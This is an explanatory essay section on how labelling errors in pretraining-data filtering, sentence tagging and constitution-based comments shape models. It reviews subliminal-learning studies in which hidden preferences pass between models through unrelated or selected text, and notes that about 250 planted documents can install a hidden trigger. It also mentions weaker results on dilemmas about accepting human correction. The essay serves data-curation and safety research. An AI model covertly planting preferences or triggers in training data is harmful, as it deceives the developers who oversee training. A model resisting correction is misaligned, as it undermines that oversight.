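### Does a teacher pass on its own leanings?

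A teacher's preferences can reach the new model by changing what the corpus contains. If the teacher gives one side of a political argument higher quality scores, the new model trains on more of that side. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared three families of open models with their training data on eight policy issues. For most of the models, the political skew of the data correlated strongly with the positions the model took, even before it was trained as an assistant. The obvious explanation is that the data caused the positions, though a correlation can't show this.

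Researchers have also found that one model can pass a preference to another through text unrelated to that preference, an effect called *subliminal learning*. In Cloud, Le and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning*, a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. According to Anthropic, the effect also occurred with code and mathematical reasoning, and it persisted after the researchers removed every explicit reference to the preference. It occurred only when both models started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* later reported that a fondness for Catholicism or Ronald Reagan could pass between different model families through normal-looking text.

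In all these experiments, the biased model wrote the training text. A teacher that labels a corpus only helps choose among texts others wrote, so it has much less influence over each word.

Selection alone can be enough under favourable conditions. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, worked with existing collections of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They gave a model an instruction s, such as to love owls, and calculated how much it raised the probability of each answer r to a prompt p:

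score = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

Only the pairs in which the instruction most strongly favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one were kept. Models trained on these pairs, even models from a different family, took on the behaviour in the instruction. One model began to answer in Spanish although the original collection contained no Spanish.

Their explanation is that almost any text has a tiny correlation with almost any behaviour. One correlation is negligible, but thousands in the same direction add up. MIT lecture notes on the subject describe this as amplifying tendencies the model already has.

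The method depends on a score designed to find the hidden preference, which a quality score is not. Suppose each document leans slightly towards or away from owls, and these leanings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer keeps the top tenth by quality, the average leaning of the kept documents is about 1.75 × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the quality score and the leaning. If ρ is 0.05, the average shifts by about 0.09. A score that measured the leaning perfectly would shift it by 1.75, twenty times as much.

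Aden-Ali and colleagues also expect selection to be less effective on ordinary examples than on pairs of answers, because ordinary examples tend to be less varied. Pretraining text is varied but doesn't come in pairs, so we can't tell from their results how effective selection would be on it.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) gave the biased model even less control over the content. An unbiased model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a copy told to love a certain animal determined the best and worst, again through a score that compared it with an unbiased model. Training the first model on these choices increased its preference for the animal, though the effect was weak for pandas.

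The experiment most like ordinary curation is in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made eight nearly identical versions of each of 8,000 photographs. Models trained to prefer owls then chose the version that best fitted a human-written caption, using a score that did not refer to owls. In one of four model families, new models trained on the chosen pictures picked owls from a list of eight animals 39.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% after selection by neutral models. In the other three families, the increase was about one percentage point.

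When there was no list to choose from, the new models showed no consistent increase in owl answers. The effect also did not pass the researchers' test in any of the four cases where the new model started from a different base model. Weaker owl preferences produced weaker effects. The researchers did not test biases that arise naturally.

Distillation also makes it harder for the teacher's hidden preferences to affect the labels. The teacher usually gives each document a whole-number score, and a small student from another model family learns to predict that score. The student will probably treat most of the hidden preferences as noise. Visible preferences, such as one against informal writing, are much easier to learn, so a developer should worry about those first.

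### An experiment with known errors

None of these studies compares random and systematic label errors in the same corpus. That comparison requires documents whose correct labels are certain, and a developer can get them by planting text in the corpus. The planted text might describe invented diseases, with some facts mainly in forum posts and others mainly in articles. The developer could also plant harmless writing in a known dialect to measure the harm done by false flags.

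The developer would then train models on ten versions of the corpus. One is unfiltered and one is filtered perfectly. Four have misses, at rates of 2% and 10%, either scattered at random or concentrated in the forum posts. The last four have false flags, at rates of 1% and 5%, either scattered at random or concentrated in the dialect. Every version needs the same number of training tokens, so that a filter doesn't look harmful just because it left less text.

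Three runs of each version at each of three sizes would require 90 models. At the prices estimated earlier for models with 400 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, they would cost 30 × ($13 + $160 + $620), or about $24,000. Adding one run of each version with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens would cost another $320,000.

Half of the invented facts should appear in the same number of documents at every size, and the other half in proportion to the size of the corpus. If larger models learn the first group more easily, a level of recall that is safe for a small model may not be safe for a large one. If misses concentrated in one kind of text leave more knowledge in the model than the same rate of misses scattered across the corpus, developers need to measure recall separately for each kind of text.

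The same set-up could test whether filtering passes on a teacher's hidden preferences. Two copies of one teacher would score the same pages under the same quality rubric, but one would first be instructed to love owls. Each would then train its own student. If models trained on the two selections are equally fond of owls, at every size and with the same base model as the teacher, then ordinary quality filtering probably doesn't pass on such preferences.

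## What label errors do when documents are tagged or commented on

A developer who doesn't trust the labels can keep every document and write its label into the text, so a wrong label doesn't remove anything from the corpus. If the student classifier flags a harmless page in a minority dialect, the model still learns from that page. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argue for tagging over filtering because they want the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it.

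A model trained on tagged documents learns from the tags as well as the text. If an annotator repeatedly mislabels text in one dialect as hostile, the model learns that "hostile" partly means that dialect. A developer who then asks the model for civil text will get very little text in that dialect.

### How a model learns from tags

In *conditional training*, the method that Korbak and colleagues favour, a scoring model rates every sentence, or every line of a computer program. The developer chooses a threshold and puts a "good" tag before each sentence that reaches it and a "bad" tag before each one that doesn't. The newspaper report of a threat might look like this:

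| Tag | Sentence |
|---|---|
| good | A man wrote to a councillor last week. |
| bad | "Vote for the bypass and your house burns," he warned. |
| good | Police have arrested him. |

The language model trains on the tags and sentences as one text, by ordinary next-token prediction. If c stands for a tag and x for a sentence, training maximises

log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

By the rules of probability, this is a sum of two terms for each sentence:

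log P(cᵢ | everything before it) + log P(xᵢ | cᵢ and everything before it)

The first term teaches the model to predict the annotator's tags, including the annotator's mistakes. The second teaches it what kind of text follows each tag. To get good text from the finished model, the developer begins the prompt with the "good" tag.

Earlier researchers had mostly given each document a single tag. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence worked substantially better, which makes sense for a text like the newspaper report.

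### What a wrong tag teaches

Suppose the developer in the earlier example tags documents as hostile or civil instead of deleting the flagged ones. The documents tagged civil are the same 9,330 that filtering would have kept. A model that learns their proportions perfectly will therefore use the dialect after the "civil" tag about 0.5% of the time, the same rate as in the filtered corpus. So for text written under that tag, tagging repeats every mistake that filtering would have made.

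The "hostile" tag is less accurate. Of the 670 documents with this tag, only 180 are hostile, while 245 are harmless and in the dialect. Hostile text is about 125 times as common under this tag as under the other, and harmless dialect text is about 70 times as common, so the tag indicates dialect almost as strongly as hostility.

Random mistakes would be far less serious. If the 490 false flags had been spread evenly across harmless documents, only about 15 would have been in the dialect. The dialect would then make up 2.2% of the text tagged hostile and 3.0% of the text tagged civil, and the model would learn almost no connection between the dialect and the hostile tag.

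Tagging still has an advantage over deletion. The model has read all 294 harmless dialect documents instead of 49, so it should understand the dialect much better and be easier to train later to write in it, if the developer wants that. The developer can also leave documents near the threshold untagged. This avoids teaching the model doubtful labels, but it doesn't help with mistakes the annotator makes confidently.

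### Three behaviours and five objectives

Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training on small models that saw 3.3 billion tokens. They tried to reduce three things: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. They compared ordinary training with five objectives that use the scores:

- conditional training;
- filtering, which drops low-scoring documents and repeats the rest to make up the training budget;
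- unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences;
- two methods from reinforcement learning, reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression, which give more weight to better-scoring text.

Conditional training did best overall. It cut the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a factor of 13. Filtering was the best or second-best at reducing unwanted output, and it beat conditional training on Python style. But for personal information and code, filtering moved the model's output further from that of GPT-3 (or its programming version) than any other method did. The researchers used this distance as a rough measure of general ability. On tests of language understanding, models trained conditionally came closest to the ordinary ones. Filtering did as well or better on a programming test.

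These results support the claim that tagging preserves what a model can learn from bad text. They don't show the effect of wrong labels, because the researchers scored the models' output with the same scorers that had labelled the training text. If a scorer wrongly labelled a dialect as abuse, a model that stopped using the dialect would get a better score.

The researchers also tested labelling only part of the training text. They trained models in the ordinary way on the first half, or the first nine tenths, and used the scores only for the rest. For personal information, the output score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels on the last half and 0.0023 with labels on the last tenth (lower is better). Labelling less text saves computation but weakens the effect. Every document in the labelled part had a label, so these runs don't show what happens when an annotator misses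 scattered documents.

### Comments instead of tags

A comment can explain what is wrong with a text or indicate that nothing is. Synthetic Persona Pretraining (Minder et al., August 2026) uses this idea by writing an assistant's opinions into the pretraining text.

The selected documents were those that SafeLM's harm classifier scored 3 or more, plus a random sample of lower-scoring text with the same number of tokens. The flagged documents made up 5.5% of the corpus's 500 billion tokens, and the two groups together contained 51.4 million documents.

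Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters, then wrote a comment of about 53 tokens for each document. It had a *constitution* to follow, a list of 35 short articles on matters such as privacy, deception and animal welfare. The comments are in the first person and cite any relevant articles by number. For harmless text, the model was instructed to write one very short sentence saying that nothing is at stake.

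Each comment goes at a random point in its document, after a marker that later introduces the assistant's replies in conversation. The generator receives only the text before that point. The new language model learns to predict both the document and the comment, but the researchers block it from using the comment when it predicts the rest of the document. A tag placed before a text changes the model's predictions of the text itself, whereas these comments change only its predictions of what the assistant would think of the passage before them.

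Writing the comments took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as training a 3-billion-parameter model on the finished corpus. The same comments can be reused to train larger models, where writing them would be a smaller share of the total compute.

### How people checked the comments

Six of the researchers reviewed 83 trial comments, some more than once, for a total of 120 reviews. They rated each comment from 1 to 5 for relevance, specificity, use of the constitution and tone, and decided whether to accept it. They then adjusted the instructions for a judge, the language model Kimi K2.5, to bring its verdicts closer to theirs. After about 50 revisions, kappa had risen from 0.37 to 0.55, and the judge's verdicts matched the reviewers' about 80% of the time. Repeating the test with the same instructions could change kappa by about 0.13, so some of the improvement may be noise.

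Qwen was chosen to write the comments based on the judge's acceptance rates. On 5,000 documents, the judge accepted 95.4% of Qwen's comments and between 88.8% and 93.4% of those from three other models. The other models did noticeably worse on harmful documents. At a harm score of 4, the judge accepted about 91% of Qwen's comments and only 77% of those from GLM-4.5-Air.

The judge's verdicts differ from people's on one comment in five, so its 95.4% pass rate doesn't show that people would accept that share of the comments. Even at that rate, about 2.4 million of the 51.4 million comments would fail. The human reviewers had all co-written the paper, and Minder and colleagues report no human check of a random sample from the final set. By the standards of the audit described earlier, they know little about how often the comments are wrong.

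### Results against the unfiltered and filtered models

Minder and colleagues trained five 3-billion-parameter models on the same 500 billion tokens. One was trained in the ordinary way, and a second, filtered model was given the harmful documents but wasn't trained to predict them. The other three had comments added to the documents in the main stage of training, in a final stage, or in both. All five were then trained as assistants on the same 300,000 conversations, with replies that Qwen had written under the same constitution.

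The first test has 678 questions, each with four courses of action, one of which fits the constitution, so guessing would score 25%. The model with comments throughout chose the fitting action 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the scores were 37% with comments throughout, 30% with filtering and 26% with ordinary training.

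The second test uses moral dilemmas that the training data did not target, such as whether an AI should report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The 3-billion-parameter model with comments throughout chose a risky action, such as deceiving people, 18 points less often than the ordinary model. Neither filtering nor adding comments only at the end gave such an improvement. At 1.7 billion parameters, the reduction was only 2 points.

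The third test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. All three models with comments resisted them better than both the ordinary and the filtered model. Late comments worked at least as well here as comments throughout. Neither gain came from refusing more harmless requests.

The results depend heavily on the training as an assistant. Before that training, the ordinary model had a constitution score of 49.3% and the model with comments throughout had 52.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers used the conversations' original replies instead of Qwen's, most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. They trained only one model of each kind at each size, so some of the results could be due to chance differences between training runs.

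### Where a classifier error goes

The SafeLM classifier made many mistakes on this corpus. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents the classifier had scored 5, Opus agreed on 2.7% and scored 61% as 0 or 1. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, chemical safety sheets, spam and source code. Opus also gave a lower score to 85% of the sampled documents the classifier had scored 3.

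These figures give a lower bound on the share of flags that are false. Documents scoring 3 make up 57% of flagged documents, and those scoring 5 make up 21%. If Opus's scores are correct, at least 0.57 × 85% + 0.21 × 61%, or about 61%, of flagged documents should have scored below 3.

This many false flags would be disastrous for a filter, but here the document stays and each false flag uses only about one second of GPU time. The generator's prompt doesn't mention the harm score, so the comment on a safety sheet can say that there is nothing to object to. The method needs comments on harmless text anyway, because in smaller models, commenting only on the flagged documents worsened both constitution following and resistance to jailbreaks. The good overall results with such an imprecise classifier are the best evidence so far that false flags do little harm when documents are commented on.

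Label errors also make the comparison with filtering less conclusive. The filtered model lost 27.6 billion tokens of training text, most of it probably harmless. In an early post on the project, Minder, Jiao and colleagues had also found that filtering made 1.7-billion-parameter models no safer. A more precise filter might do better.

The researchers checked only flagged documents, so they don't know how many harmful ones the classifier missed. In SafeLM's tests, a classifier of the same type missed about a third of the pages that its teacher had scored 3 or more. A missed document gets a comment only if it falls in the random sample of lower-scoring text, a chance of about 1 in 17. Otherwise the model trains on it without a comment, as in ordinary pretraining. This is a milder failure than under conditional training, where the same document would get a "good" tag.

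Some errors recur because the corpus repeats its better documents two to seven times. The researchers scored each document once and copied the score to its duplicates, so one missed document can leave seven copies without a comment.

A correctly flagged document can also get a useless comment if the comment comes before the harmful part. Insertion points are rare at the start and evenly spread after the first fifth of the document. If the only harmful part is halfway through, about 44% of comments will come before it and may not mention any problem.

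### What a biased constitution would teach

The generator can correct the classifier's errors because it also reads each text, but no step in the pipeline similarly corrects errors in the generator's output or the constitution.

One article of the constitution opposes practices that cause animals significant unnecessary suffering, and the accompanying guidelines say that a passage on industrial farming may raise this issue without mentioning it. Many people would agree, though many farmers would not. If one commented document in a thousand is about raising livestock, the model will be trained on about 51,000 comments on the subject, all in the voice of the assistant it will become. The model will probably learn whatever view of farming the generator expresses as the assistant's own opinion.

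Some evidence suggests that such opinions would last. Minder and colleagues removed from the assistant training every conversation that cited a particular article. The model with comments throughout still cited the missing articles at 21% of the usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. Changing the share of safety examples in the assistant training from 0% to 60% also had little effect on the constitution and dilemma scores. If pretraining comments can install good values this firmly, they can presumably install bad ones too. Tice and colleagues found that text about AI can make a model's behaviour better or worse.

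Omissions from the constitution can matter too. The model with comments throughout made fewer risky choices overall, but the ordinary model did best on dilemmas about accepting correction from people. This may be because the constitution has no article on whether an AI should accept correction, though this category has at most a few hundred dilemmas.

The generator's biases would spread in the same way, even under a perfect constitution. All 19 models in Törnberg's tests rated texts in African American Vernacular English as less professional than the same texts in standard English. This bias could affect comments based on the constitution's article about suiting tone to context. If the dialect's share of the commented documents matches its estimated share of FineWeb, 0.03%, about 15,000 of them are in it. If the generator objected to the tone of half, the model would be trained on thousands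 of comments in which its future self disapproves of how some people write. About 250 planted documents were enough to install a hidden trigger, although those all taught the same response.

The researchers' main test would miss a bias in the constitution, because it scores answers against that same constitution. A model trained on a one-sided constitution would score well by giving one-sided answers. The dilemmas are a better check, since other researchers wrote them.

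One advantage of the constitution over a classifier is that anyone can read it. People with different politics and backgrounds could read its 35 short articles in an afternoon. Checking the generator takes more work. A developer could collect its comments on farming, religion or dialect and show them to people who know the subject, or give it the same text in two styles and compare its comments.

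### Removal, tags and comments compared

| Error | Removal | Tags | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful document missed | Stays in the corpus | Stays, with a "good" tag | Stays, usually without a comment |
| Harmless documents flagged at random | Lost, but similar text remains | Kept; the tag becomes less precise | Kept; the comment can note that nothing is wrong |
| One kind of harmless text flagged repeatedly | Mostly lost | Kept, but the model avoids it under the "good" tag | Kept; harmful if the generator shares the bias |
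| Biased rubric or constitution | The corpus tilts one way | The tag tilts, but the developer can stop using it | The assistant learns the bias as its own view |

Even when every label is right, a model trained on tagged or commented documents still learns the harmful text, so tags and comments can't be the only protection against knowledge that is dangerous in itself. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead removed text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to guessing, while preserving its useful abilities.

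Most of the table is based on reasoning rather than measurement. Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues trained models on the same text with different rates of labelling error. The experiment with invented diseases and a planted dialect, described in the previous section, could be extended to do this. Each of its nine filtered versions would need a tagged and a commented counterpart, with the same errors in the same documents. Training these at the three smaller sizes, with three runs of each, would add 162 models and cost about $43,000, plus a few thousand dollars to write the comments.

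Minder and colleagues prepared 60,000 planted documents about fictional science and hidden triggers, with comments on varying shares of them. They left the documents in the training mix but did not run the experiments they had planned. EPFL DLAB, the laboratory behind the project, has released the data and all the model checkpoints, which anyone could now use to test how much it matters when comments miss some of the documents on a subject.

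Testing the effect of false flags would still require new training runs. If the objection to tags is right, a model trained with false "bad" tags concentrated in the dialect will avoid the dialect under the "good" tag about as much as the filtered model does, but will predict dialect text much better when given the "bad" tag. The model trained on commented documents should write the dialect normally, unless the generated comments also criticise the dialect.
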